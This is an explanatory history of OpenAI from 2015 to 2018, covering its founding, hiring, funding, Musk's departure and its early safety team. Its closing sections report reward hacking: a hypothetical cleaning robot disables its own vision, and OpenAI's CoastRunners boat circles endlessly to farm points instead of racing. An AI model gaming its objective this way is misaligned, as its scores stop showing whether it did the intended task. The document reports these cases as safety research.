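# OpenAI's first years in San Francisco, 2015 to 2018

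## How did OpenAI begin, and who worked in Greg Brockman's apartment?

OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory with nine researchers and engineers and no product. It stayed purely nonprofit until March 2019, when it created a company that could take investors' money and offer them limited returns. For the first months, its staff worked in co-founder Greg Brockman's apartment in the Mission District. They later moved to the nearby Pioneer Building, a former trunk factory.

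Much of the evidence about this period comes from a lawsuit. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and donated to it, sued over its move away from being a pure nonprofit, and a federal jury in Oakland heard the case, *Musk v. Altman*, in April and May 2026. According to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), the jurors took less than two hours to side with OpenAI, whose lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late. Musk said he would appeal. The verdict did not depend on who did what in 2015, so several disagreements about the founding remain unresolved, and the witnesses who described it had a stake in how those disagreements are settled.

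### Why a nonprofit, and why Google

By 2015 deep learning, in which a program learns rules from large amounts of data, was quickly improving image and speech recognition. Many of its leading experts worked for a handful of companies. Google had a research group, Google Brain, and in 2014 had bought DeepMind, a London laboratory that aimed to build general-purpose AI. Facebook also had a laboratory, FAIR.

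In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2015) argued that AI might eventually reach human performance on "virtually every intellectual task" and that nobody could predict when. It said that by then there should be a leading laboratory that would put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. The founders reasoned that running OpenAI as a charity, with no duty to earn a return for shareholders, would leave them free to publish their work and share any patents.

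The announcement said "human-level AI". The more usual term is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which means AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of work. Definitions vary a little. Brockman and his co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote in 2019 of automated systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Local News Matters, in its trial coverage, set a lower bar of matching human abilities over a very broad range of activities.

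*OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the announcement on launch day. In that copy, the founders wanted AI distributed as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". The sentence on OpenAI's site now ends "as possible", without the word "safely".

The founders wrote much more about Google in their private emails than in the public text. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator (YC), emailed Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first", and he asked whether YC should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the founders' released correspondence.

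Musk gave a different account, testifying that OpenAI essentially came out of an argument with Larry Page, Google's co-founder, who called him a "speciesist" for ranking human survival above that of AI. He told the court that Google had all the money, computers and talent at the time, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The two accounts are compatible, since Musk may well have quarrelled with Page before Altman wrote to him. But in the surviving letters, Altman proposes the laboratory, and Musk first replies, "Probably worth a conversation".

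### The dinner, Napa and a structure

By 24 June, Altman had a plan to start with seven to ten people in a spare YC building in Mountain View, south of San Francisco. A foundation would own the technology, and five people would decide how to use it when the right use was not obvious: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Researchers would get a competitive salary and YC equity, so that their financial gain would not depend on what they built. Musk agreed to all of it.

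The plan was therefore well developed before the dinner at which most of the founding group first discussed it. Brockman, in his blog post *#define CTO OpenAI*, dates that dinner to August 2015 and lists Musk, Altman, Sutskever, himself and "a handful of others". He writes that everyone brought their own ideas but Musk and Altman had a "crisp vision", which fits the June emails. The August date depends on his account, because there are no compiled emails between late June and November, and none of them mentions the dinner. Altman, in *Greg*, a blog post in praise of Brockman, recalls organising the dinner and driving him home afterwards, but gives no date. He writes that Brockman asked questions for the first half of the drive, said he was in, and spent the second half planning logistics.

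Brockman had recently left the payments company Stripe, where he had been chief technology officer, and began gathering a team. An early offsite in Napa produced what he later described as a three-step technical plan. Farnam Street's *Greg Brockman*, the page for a podcast interview with him, says OpenAI followed that plan for a decade. That may be true in outline, but the emphasis changed considerably. In emails published by OpenAI (2024), Sutskever told Musk in February 2016 that large computing clusters mattered less than ideas, and that ideas came from top people. In July 2017 he wrote to Musk that hardware limits which breakthroughs are possible.

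Altman and Musk discussed money and control that autumn. In October Altman discussed a $100 million commitment and hoped to have Gates "locked down next week", but doubted that Mark Zuckerberg would give anything because Facebook had its own AI lab, FAIR. He also proposed a small safety board to act as a "second key" before they released anything dangerous. Musk replied that governance was critical because he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) includes the exchange.

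On 20 November Altman described a Delaware nonprofit under the name YC AI, with himself, Musk and Sutskever on the board. Musk objected that it sounded like a YC subsidiary and added that a standard corporation with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. OpenAI has since used that line to argue that he doubted the nonprofit from the start, but this reading is selective. In another email that month, summarised by The Verge, Musk proposed an "independent, pure play 501c3", a tax-exempt charity with no company attached. He seems to have been trying out structures, as Altman was. His first suggestion for a name was "Freemind", meant to contrast the project with what he saw as DeepMind's wish for one system to rule them all.

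The billion-dollar figure was also Musk's idea. On 22 November Brockman sent him a draft of the announcement. Musk replied that they needed a figure far above $100 million "to avoid sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. He suggested announcing a commitment of $1 billion and said he would cover whatever others did not. In the announcement, OpenAI said it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the sum in the next few years. The nonprofit ended up raising far less than $1 billion. OpenAI later said that it had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, Fortune (2024) reported.

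### Launch day and the fight over Sutskever

The founders launched OpenAI on 11 December, during NIPS, the main annual machine-learning conference. They held a small event near the venue the next day, according to the blog post *OpenAI* (2015). Sutskever was research director and Brockman chief technology officer. The other founding members were Trevor Blackwell, Vicki Cheung, Andrej Karpathy, Durk Kingma, John Schulman, Pamela Vagata and Wojciech Zaremba. Altman and Musk were co-chairs. The five advisers included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and the Berkeley roboticist Pieter Abbeel.

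OpenAI listed its donors as Altman, Brockman, Musk, the LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman, YC's Jessica Livingston, the investor Peter Thiel, Amazon Web Services, the Indian technology company Infosys, and YC Research, the incubator's nonprofit arm. Gates, Omidyar and Moskovitz, three of the five people in Altman's June plan, were not on the list. News reports led with the famous names. The World Economic Forum's *How can we ensure AI benefits humanity?* (2015), published with the news site Quartz, described the laboratory as led by Musk and Altman, in that order.

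Three days before the launch, Musk had told Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent." On the morning of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind planned to make large counteroffers to everyone on the team the next day, and that its people were already "cornering" OpenAI's recruits at the conference. He asked Musk whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The founders went ahead that day, with the news due out at 1:30 in the afternoon. The emails in *OpenAI Email Archives* contain no sign that rival offers had delayed the launch earlier.

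Musk replied to Altman that morning by asking whether Sutskever had given a solid yes. Sutskever was then at Google and had helped to start the deep learning boom. At the trial, Musk and Brockman gave different accounts of who had persuaded him to leave. Musk claimed a central role. *At his OpenAI trial, Musk relitigates an old friendship* reports that he has said more than once that the hire ended his friendship with Page, who felt betrayed and cut off contact. Brockman told the jury that he had done the hard part himself. He testified, Local News Matters reported, that Sutskever would commit and then waver, that the two of them talked several times, and that he pressed Sutskever shortly before the announcement and got a yes by text message.

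The emails from that day support Brockman on timing. At 12:15 Altman told Musk that Sutskever was "committed committed" and had just given his word, so Musk heard the final answer from Altman rather than obtaining it himself. This doesn't settle who had made the job attractive. Musk had offered that morning to call anyone who seemed uncertain. According to Wang (2026), in *Musk v. Altman live updates* for the local television station ABC7, Brockman agreed on the stand that Musk had helped to recruit top people, that his name lent OpenAI credibility, and that some candidates were eager to meet him.

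In the blog post about Brockman, Altman wrote that "he recruited the founding team". Altman was a defendant alongside Brockman in 2026, but he wrote the post as a tribute rather than to answer Musk's claim, so it is a little more useful than the testimony. Most likely, Musk was a large part of the attraction and Brockman did the persuading.

### The apartment

Altman's June plan had put the team in Mountain View, and in November he was still suggesting that it share a building with YC. OpenAI's 2016 application for tax-exempt status listed Mountain View as its base, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. But the staff worked in Brockman's apartment, about 35 miles north.

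Altman gives the fullest description of the arrangement in a single sentence. He writes that Brockman took on all the non-technical jobs at the beginning: defining the culture, making offers, organising offsites, "letting everyone work out of his apartment", ordering supplies and cleaning up after meals. Altman and Musk did not work there day to day. Altman writes that both were busy with day jobs, and that Brockman kept things moving despite imperfect information and slow communication with them. "Everyone" would therefore mean the nine founding members and whoever joined in the following months. Ian Goodfellow, a well-known researcher from Google Brain, arrived in March 2016 and would have been among the first to join them.

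Jurors saw a photograph from the apartment period on 5 May 2026, Brockman's second day of testimony. Wang describes it as showing employees at work in Brockman's San Francisco home. It is good evidence for Altman's anecdote, which otherwise depends on the memories of people who are fond of the story. Wang does not identify the people in the photograph or give its date, so we cannot tell from it who was there in any particular month.

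In February 2016 Musk wrote that OpenAI needed a result within six to nine months that was significant enough to make talented people around the world "sit up and take notice". Sutskever replied that OpenAI could safely expect a conventionally significant result because its people were good, but that one that changed the field would take longer and carry more risk. He added that AI systems could not yet learn well without labelled examples, carry what they had learned from one task to another, or keep learning over a lifetime, and that OpenAI was "doing pretty badly with language right now".

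OpenAI released one of its early products, OpenAI Gym, in beta in 2016. Gym is a collection of simulated tasks and games for reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to earn a high score, or reward. A program playing a video game, for example, tries moves more or less at random at first, and training makes it more likely to repeat the ones that led to points. Gym gave researchers everywhere the same tasks, so that they could compare methods. According to The Verge, OpenAI's tax return for that year listed Gym along with "nearly half a dozen" research papers, a conference and the building of a safety team.

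### Hiring against richer rivals

In his first offer letters, in November 2015, Brockman offered a salary of $175,000 and a 0.25 per cent stake in each batch of YC startups that the employee was present for. As a charity, OpenAI had no shares of its own to give, so it offered the YC stake instead. Brockman also promised unlimited holiday and recommended taking four weeks a year.

In drafts of the launch announcement, Musk and Altman both conceded that "the pay is low compared to what others will offer". By 11 December somebody had changed the clause to call the work "difficult", and the published version does not mention pay. Within a day, after the DeepMind scare, OpenAI also raised every founding member's salary by $100,000, to $275,000, and asked each of them to promise personally to ignore all counteroffers.

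Brockman told Musk in an email on 21 February 2016, included in *OpenAI Email Archives*, that new recruits would get $175,000 in salary and a target bonus of $125,000, which they could take in cash or as YC or SpaceX stock. The bonus could range from nothing for a weak performer to far more than the target for a strong one. Brockman thought the stock sounded better than the cash. OpenAI valued the YC shares at a discount of 20 per cent for each of the eight years before anyone could sell them, so a $125,000 bonus bought shares with an eventual value of $125,000 ÷ 0.8⁸, or roughly $750,000. He admitted that the shares were hard to value exactly.

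He also listed what other companies were paying people whom OpenAI had hired or wanted.

| Researcher | Pay or offer elsewhere, per year | OpenAI's terms in February 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| John Schulman | DeepMind: $250,000 in total, perhaps negotiable to $300,000 | $275,000 plus YC stock |
| Wojciech Zaremba | Facebook: about $1.25 million, a verbal offer | $275,000 plus YC stock |
| Ian Goodfellow | Google: $165,000 in cash plus $600,000 in stock | Founding-team terms, if he accepted |
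| Andrew Tulloch | Facebook: $800,000, much of it in stock | $175,000 plus $125,000 target bonus |

The amount of pay that recruits stood to lose by joining OpenAI varied widely. Schulman lost nothing compared with DeepMind's opening offer. Zaremba gave up most of a million dollars a year, assuming Facebook would have put its figure in writing. Brockman reported that Tulloch was close to accepting but worried about the size of the pay cut. Goodfellow said money was not his main concern, but he wanted to be able to buy a house in the Bay Area. OpenAI and Facebook both paid interns $9,000 a month, but Facebook also provided free housing.

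Brockman asked whether to keep pay offers at their current level. Musk told him to raise them, writing that without the world's best people OpenAI would "get whipped by Deepmind".

OpenAI's tax filing for 2016 shows that it paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million that year and Goodfellow more than $800,000 (Metz, 2018, *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations*). Abbeel, who had gone from adviser to employee in June, received $425,000. The figures include signing bonuses, according to a longer passage of Metz's report on the blog dagblog, so they overstate what the three could expect in an ordinary year. Even so, Goodfellow earned more in ten months at OpenAI than the $765,000 a year Google had been paying him. Brockman's flat pay scale evidently did not hold for the most sought-after researchers. OpenAI probably departed from it through signing bonuses, an option Brockman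 had raised in the February email.

OpenAI spent $11 million in its first year, including more than $7 million on salaries and benefits, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI experts’ salaries are topping $1 million*. Sutskever, Goodfellow and Abbeel together accounted for around two-fifths of that payroll.

Money was only part of OpenAI's pitch to candidates. Altman describes Brockman researching each candidate's background, planning every detail of the interviews and following up persistently. Musk urged the team to look at people without a degree who were "obviously brilliant", and to hire them before they made a breakthrough. Openness also helped with recruiting. When Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, complained in January 2016 about OpenAI's enthusiasm for giving AI research away, Sutskever told his colleagues that they could stop sharing the science as they came closer to building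 AI. In the short and perhaps medium term, he wrote, sharing everything was the right strategy "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup". The launch announcement had encouraged publishing without mentioning a time limit.

OpenAI's 2016 tax return lists 52 employees, too many to work in an apartment. Nobody seems to have recorded when the team moved out. The nearest evidence is the lease on the Pioneer Building, which Musk's adviser Jared Birchall negotiated in June 2016. He sent Musk the signed copy on 1 July and said the owner would arrange an inspection whenever they liked, according to the exhibits that The Verge lists. The staff are therefore very unlikely to have worked there before July. This suggests that they worked in Brockman's apartment for about half a year, or less if they moved somewhere else in between.

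## What was OpenAI like in the Pioneer Building, and who paid for it?

The Pioneer Building is at 3180 18th Street, on the corner of Folsom Street in the Mission District. The three-storey wooden building dates from 1902 and has 37,100 square feet of floor space. C. A. Malm & Co. made trunks there until the 1930s. Stripe, Brockman's former employer, later had offices there, so Brockman probably already knew the building.

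OpenAI most likely moved in around September 2016, about two months after Musk received the signed lease. He paid for its office space from that September, according to FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a pretrial ruling in *Musk v. Altman*. The Real Deal's *OpenAI exits San Francisco HQ after Elon Musk stops paying rent* (2024), a property news article, also dates the move to 2016. Neither mentions another office between the apartment and the Pioneer Building. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI moved directly from one to the other, because neither the judge nor the reporter had any reason to mention a short stay elsewhere.

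Musk paid OpenAI's rent in the building. His brain-implant company, Neuralink, also had its headquarters there for a time.

### The rent and the donations

Musk rented the building through a company called Musk Industries and let OpenAI use it without an ordinary lease of its own. Someone familiar with the deal described it to reporters as a less formal agreement. The arrangement lasted until September 2020. OpenAI then stayed for almost four more years, so the end of Musk's payments can't by itself explain why it left in 2024, although The Real Deal's headline implies that it does.

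Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who presided over the case, put Musk's total contribution at about $38 million. A third of this, $12.7 million, was rent, and Musk paid just under $10 million of that rent after he resigned from the board in February 2018. He gave the rest in cash, at $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017. AP's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* dates the whole sum to between December 2015 and May 2017, but that period can only be right for the cash, which comes to about five quarterly payments.

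Musk gave the cash indirectly, first through Y Combinator's nonprofit arm, which collected money for OpenAI until OpenAI had its own tax exemption, and later through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund gets an immediate tax deduction and may recommend where the money goes, but the fund owns it. OpenAI's lawyers therefore argued that the cash donations were not legally Musk's and that he could not sue over them. Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss the case on that ground.

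In the same court filing, OpenAI (2025) reported charitable contributions of about $133.2 million between 2016 and 2020. Musk gave a little under 30 per cent of that if the rent counts towards the total, and about a fifth if it doesn't. He was the biggest backer in 2017, but over the five years other donors together gave far more. Altman testified that he gave $3.75 million when OpenAI started and then gave early employees equity he owned worth "a multiple of that", according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). In 2016 Microsoft sold OpenAI computing power at a discount in return for being named as a sponsor.

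### Who was in the building, and how they worked

According to Field and Lopatto's (2026) report from the courtroom, Brockman told the jury that Altman was around much more often than Musk. Brockman and Altman were co-defendants, but the emails also suggest that Musk was there less. In June 2017 Sutskever began sending Musk an update every two weeks, partly so that the team could get more out of his visits. Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk, carried messages between him and the founders. In January 2018 Musk wrote that he had "had trouble engaging with OpenAI in recent months". He did not stay away completely after he left the board, since that December Altman suggested discussing money "next time you're at Pioneer".

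Brockman testified that Alec Radford, a researcher, once showed Musk an early chatbot, and Musk kept calling it stupid and saying that a kid on the internet could do better. By Brockman's account, Radford was so demoralised that he almost left AI research, and Brockman and Sutskever spent a lot of time rebuilding his confidence. Brockman told the story, which appears in WIRED's *I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me*, to show that Musk was unfit to run an AI company, so he had a reason to make it vivid. Radford stayed, and in 2018 he was the lead author of the paper that introduced GPT, the first of the language models that led to ChatGPT.

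Brockman wanted researchers and engineers to work as partners, according to a profile of him by AI Engineer, a conference organiser. The new staff listed in OpenAI's early *Team update* fit this aim. Jeremy Schlatter, an engineer from Google and the email company Mailgun, built tools for recording how people used Universe, OpenAI's software for training AI systems on games and other programs. Jakub Pachocki, a champion competitive programmer, later co-led one of the laboratory's largest research projects. Brockman had no research background, but he later adapted the first GPT model for conversation and worked on making it generate text faster.

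The two kinds of work clearly overlapped, but it is less clear that OpenAI treated the people who did them as equals. Its highest salaries in 2016 went to well-known researchers.

OpenAI also cared less about publishing papers than an academic laboratory would. "We don't encourage paper writing", Brockman told Musk in January 2018. He preferred to judge the laboratory by systems people could see working, and thought only two major ones had appeared anywhere in the previous five years: DeepMind's AlphaZero, which taught itself to play board games, and OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2.

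### Dota 2

In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base. OpenAI began with a simpler version, one player against one. Its program, or bot, learned by self-play, practising against copies of itself. Its opponent improved whenever it did, and nobody had to write down good strategies in advance. Sutskever told Musk that this was a way to get "something out of nothing", because the rules of a game can be simple while the best way to play it is very complicated.

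Pachocki and Szymon Sidor started with 16 processor cores on a desktop machine, Brockman recalled on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by Stripe co-founder John Collison. They went to 32, and after that it seemed to Brockman that every week they doubled the number again and the Dota bot became twice as good. By 12 June 2017, every Dota experiment was using more than 1,000 cores, according to Sutskever's update to Musk.

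The project was hard to manage. Brockman had scheduled which player the bot would beat by which date, but the team missed the first milestone. He concluded that he could set dates for trying an experiment or adding a feature, but not for results. In mid-July the bot beat OpenAI's best test player, who ranked in the top 30 in North America, though people could still defeat it by playing strangely.

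In August the team took the bot to The International, the game's annual championship, to play against professionals. On the first day it won 3–0, 3–0 and 2–1. The one loss worried the team because the opponent had used an item that had not been part of the bot's training. Staff stayed up until four in the morning to add the item and start a new training run.

The retrained bot looked broken because it took easily avoidable damage at the start of a game. The semi-professional testing it moved in to finish it off, but lost. The bot had learned to lure opponents in by appearing weak. Its openings were still poor, so the team combined the old and new bots, presumably using the old one for the opening and the new one afterwards. The combined bot beat the player Brockman called the best in the world, a victory OpenAI dates to 11 August 2017.

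Brockman now says that OpenAI noticed that more computing power makes AI better while working on Dota, where the gains "just never did" run out, and that it had not set out to prove this. The emails from 2017 partly support his account, though he is speaking in hindsight. To win the match, the team also needed a person to find the gap in the bot's training, and then an improvised fix for its openings. Sutskever was drawing the same lesson about computing power from other laboratories, especially Google and Facebook, which had recently shown that hundreds of chips could work on a single experiment.

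### What the computers would cost

Sutskever explained the consequences to Musk in June and July 2017. He wrote that a large computer cluster used to let a laboratory run more experiments but not bigger ones, so a university group could keep up with Google. Now a laboratory could combine hundreds of graphics chips, or GPUs, and run an experiment 100 times larger in about the same time. The smallest cluster a laboratory needed to compete had grown by a factor of 10 to 100.

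OpenAI had 600 GPUs. Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had around 100,000 and Facebook's laboratory 15,000 to 20,000. He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost up to $12 million for equipment and $5–6 million to run it over the following year. After that, spending would have to grow exponentially. He thought AGI could eventually be built with less than $10 billion of hardware. He also expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years, so his forecasts were too unreliable to budget from.

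Even the first step was large for a charity that had spent $11 million in 2016. Musk's cash donations came to $20 million in a full year, and the expansion alone could have used most of that. Brockman testified that computing had cost $30 million in 2017, according to The Nightly's *OpenAI executive Greg Brockman tells jury he feared Elon Musk*. That looks high compared with Sutskever's figures, and he was using it to argue that a charity could never have paid for what came later. But all the founders agreed at the time that they needed much more money.

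### The fight over control

Musk was open to a for-profit company before the Dota victory. On 13 July 2017 he met Brockman, who told Zilis that Musk thought the nonprofit had been right early on but "may not be the right one now". Brockman and Sutskever agreed. A week later Brockman proposed that OpenAI stay a nonprofit until the end of the year, become a for-profit AI and hardware company in 2018, and become a government project at an unknown date. On the night of the Dota win Musk wrote to the others: "Time to make the next step for OpenAI. This is the triggering event."

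They spent the next six weeks negotiating over who would own and run the new company. Zilis told Brockman that Musk seemed set on holding 50 to 60 per cent of the shares. Altman and Musk both wanted to be chief executive. Musk proposed to appoint four directors himself, with three seats for Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, and wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". OpenAI later published the whole email, but its one-line summary omits the end of that sentence, "but this will change quickly". Musk expected the board to grow to 12 or 16 people, and at 16 he would have had about a quarter of the influence.

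The argument was about whether the others could rely on that. Altman testified that Musk would not sign a contract limiting his control to the early days. Altman also said that when the co-founders asked what would happen to that control if Musk died, Musk answered that perhaps it should pass to his children. Fortune (2026) reported that Sutskever told the court the push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me". In Brockman's account, reported in TechCrunch's *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman*, one meeting ended with Musk picking up a painting, starting to storm out, and turning back to ask Brockman and Sutskever when they would be leaving OpenAI.

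On 15 September Musk's wealth manager registered a company for the purpose, Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. Five days later Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", though he said he didn't want it. They had doubts about Altman too, and asked why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and whether AGI was truly his main motivation. They also admitted that the prospect of a financial return had affected their own judgement.

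Within ten minutes, Musk replied that he'd had enough. He said the others could either leave and start something of their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit. He would stop funding it until they firmly committed to stay. Altman answered that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

Brockman's private notes, which Musk's lawyers obtained for the case, are probably the best evidence of what he thought, because he wrote them for himself, and they help both sides. In September he called the moment "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In November, after he and Altman had assured Musk that they were committed to the nonprofit, he wrote that he and Sutskever really wanted a b-corp, a for-profit company with a public purpose. He added that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie", and that it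 would be wrong "to steal the non-profit from" Musk. Musk therefore had good grounds for saying that his co-founders were not fully frank with him, but he had himself tried to turn OpenAI into a company, provided that he controlled it at the start.

### Musk leaves

The founders looked for other ways to raise money that winter. One was an initial coin offering, in which OpenAI would sell a new cryptocurrency to the public. Musk refused to support it and predicted a "massive loss of credibility". On 31 January 2018 he wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google" and that the only ways forward were to greatly expand OpenAI, the AI work at his car company Tesla, or both. He had already suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, with Tesla as OpenAI's "cash cow". Brockman replied that they should try their best to remain a nonprofit because OpenAI's "biggest tool is the moral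 high ground".

Musk resigned from the board on 20 February 2018 and held a farewell meeting with the staff that day. By OpenAI's account, he encouraged them to raise billions of dollars a year and said he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla, the only organization he believed could get that much money. He agreed to keep donating and advising, but only his rent payments continued.

Altman testified that Musk's departure affected OpenAI "up and down", and that people wondered whether Musk would take revenge. Altman turned to Reid Hoffman, one of OpenAI's first donors, who committed another $10 million, according to a book extract published by Big Think. In March Altman told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture that would sell hardware and services for training AI. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, was surprised and wrote to colleagues, "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors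 are aware of these plans?"

On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors at the trial found that Musk had filed his claims after the legal deadline. Their role was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed the claims, as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. Neither she nor the jury decided whether Altman and Brockman had broken a promise to Musk.

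### A campus in the Presidio

OpenAI was planning to outgrow the Pioneer Building. It had 55 people in July 2017, and in January 2018 Brockman hoped to have 100 by the end of 2018, 300 by the end of 2019 and 900 by the end of 2020. The whole building would have given 900 people about 41 square feet each, and Neuralink was using part of it.

In 2018 OpenAI and the developer Kilroy Realty proposed to take over Fort Winfield Scott, a group of about two dozen historic military buildings on 30 acres near the Golden Gate Bridge. The fort is in the Presidio, a former army post that is now a national park site. The Presidio Trust, which manages the site, wanted a campus for organisations working on environmental or social problems. SocketSite reported that OpenAI planned offices, laboratories, and housing for visiting researchers, interns and scholars.

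The pseudonymous writer gwern quoted parts of the proposal on Reddit at the time. Kilroy would lease the fort and sublet it to OpenAI, and the two would pay the full cost of restoring it. They also wanted to add two new buildings, including a transit centre. OpenAI expected to have several hundred full-time employees there and thousands of visitors a year.

To show that it could afford this, OpenAI wrote that it had raised nearly $100 million from private donors and from foundations such as Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco grant-maker. It also cited Musk and Altman's commitment to provide up to $1 billion, although Musk had left the board months earlier, and offered to get a legally binding pledge from a group of donors. gwern noticed that OpenAI's first tax return showed far less money. The $100 million is still plausible, given the $133.2 million OpenAI later reported for 2016 to 2020.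 Judging by the two figures, donations slowed after mid-2018, just as OpenAI's plans were becoming more expensive.

The Presidio Trust's staff shortlisted OpenAI and two others from nine proposals. On 27 September 2018 the board invited those three and the office-sharing company WeWork to submit full bids, according to its minutes (Presidio Trust, 2018). Board members had encouraged the finalists to work together, and by December OpenAI had joined a single bid with WeWork, the World Economic Forum and a climate group. Kilroy withdrew. SocketSite described the combined plan as a $200 million project, due to be finished in late 2023, with more than 284,000 square feet of renovated offices, over seven times the size of the Pioneer Building.

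The board rejected the proposal on 19 June 2019. According to the Presidio Trust's *Proposal to Develop Fort Winfield Scott is Rejected* (2019), the bidders had not guaranteed that the campus would keep its public mission for the whole lease, and their plan would not have supported the Trust's finances. They had also left out an adequate transport plan and the cost of moving the park police. OpenAI stayed in the Pioneer Building, where Musk kept paying the rent for another fifteen months.

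## Who were the first safety researchers, and what did they do?

Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, OpenAI's first prominent safety researchers, arrived in the summer of 2016. AI safety is research on preventing AI systems from causing harm, including when they pursue aims their makers did not intend.

Christiano was a PhD student at Berkeley who had won prizes for theoretical computer science and written extensively about controlling advanced AI. MIRI, a Berkeley institute that works on the same problem, reported in its June 2016 newsletter that he had joined OpenAI as an intern. By January 2017 he was a full-time employee. Amodei, who had a doctorate in biophysics and was a lead author of the speech-recognition system Deep Speech 2, came from Google Brain. OpenAI announced his arrival in August 2016. By November 2017 he was team lead for safety research, according to TWIML AI Podcast's *AI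 Robustness and Safety with Dario Amodei* (2017).

Some of their colleagues had previously done very different work. Tom Brown had co-founded a company that arranged for strangers to meet, and Alex Ray had built radio encryption for small satellites. OpenAI welcomed them both to the staff in January 2017. Geoffrey Irving had worked at Google Brain on neural networks that prove theorems. He later led OpenAI's Reflection Team, according to LawZero's *Geoffrey Irving*. His arrival date is uncertain, but he was at OpenAI by May 2018.

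OpenAI doesn't seem to have published the size of its safety team. Four of its employees (Christiano, Amodei, Brown and Ray) put their names to the paper or the blog post on its main safety result of June 2017. OpenAI had 55 people a month later, so these four were about 7 per cent of the staff. That is only a rough guide to the team's size, since the four may also have worked on other things and others may have helped without being named.

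Safety was a small part of what OpenAI did. Open Philanthropy (2017), which had both Amodei and Christiano as technical advisers, wrote that most of the laboratory's work went into advancing the state of the art. Jack Clark (2018), OpenAI's strategy and communications director, gave the US House of Representatives a similar description in April 2018, listing new algorithms first and safety last.

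### Five problems and a cleaning robot

Amodei and Christiano helped write the best-known safety paper of the period, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), just before they settled in at OpenAI. It was mainly a Google paper, and it listed Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané from Google Brain, Jacob Steinhardt from Stanford, Christiano from Berkeley, and John Schulman from OpenAI. Christiano was about to start at OpenAI or already had.

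"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is about accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour resulting from poor design. It sorts them into five problems and illustrates each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

| Problem | How the cleaning robot could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | It knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean |
| Reward hacking | Its reward depends on seeing no mess, so it disables its own vision |
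| Scalable oversight | Nobody has time to check every decision, and it throws out a lost phone along with the sweet wrappers |
| Safe exploration | While trying out ways of mopping, it puts a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | It takes habits that were safe in an office onto a factory floor |

Side effects and reward hacking happen when designers give a system the wrong objective. Oversight is difficult when designers know what they want but checking for it often is impractical. Unsafe exploration and distributional shift can do damage even if the objective is right, because the system is still learning or has learned from unsuitable data.

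Specialists already knew about several of these problems. The paper's contribution was to present them together as ordinary machine-learning research. Public debate had concentrated on superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals, and Olah (2016) called most of it "very hypothetical and speculative" in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) acknowledged that many researchers doubted anyone could do much about safety yet.

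Amodei and colleagues proposed experiments that a graduate student could set up. They suggested studying side effects in a simulated room where a program must move a block past a set of vases. Nobody tells it to spare the vases, and their arrangement changes every time, so it can't memorise a safe route. To study oversight, they suggested having a program learn an Atari game while showing it the true reward only occasionally. They didn't run these experiments, so the paper was a research plan with no new evidence that the problems could be solved.

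Amodei defended the approach a year later in a conversation that jefftk summarised in *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017). He thought the most valuable safety research would also help with present-day problems, and that people could work on it in the same way as the rest of machine learning. But the plan did not adequately address some difficulties, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) looked for them by comparing three of the five problems with real cases.

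### The boat that would not finish

In *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), published six months after the paper, Clark and Amodei described an example of reward hacking from OpenAI's own experiments. They had trained a program on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route but not for progress around the course. OpenAI had included the game in an internal test of racing ability, assuming that a high score would mean a well-run race.

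The program found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets over and over, just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it still scored 20 per cent higher on average than human players. The learning algorithm had worked well, but its designers had chosen the wrong score for it to maximize.

Clark and Amodei suggested several remedies, including having the program copy human players. They also thought that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. They did not test this on the boat, but the safety team was soon working on a general method for training programs with such feedback.

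### Learning from people's choices

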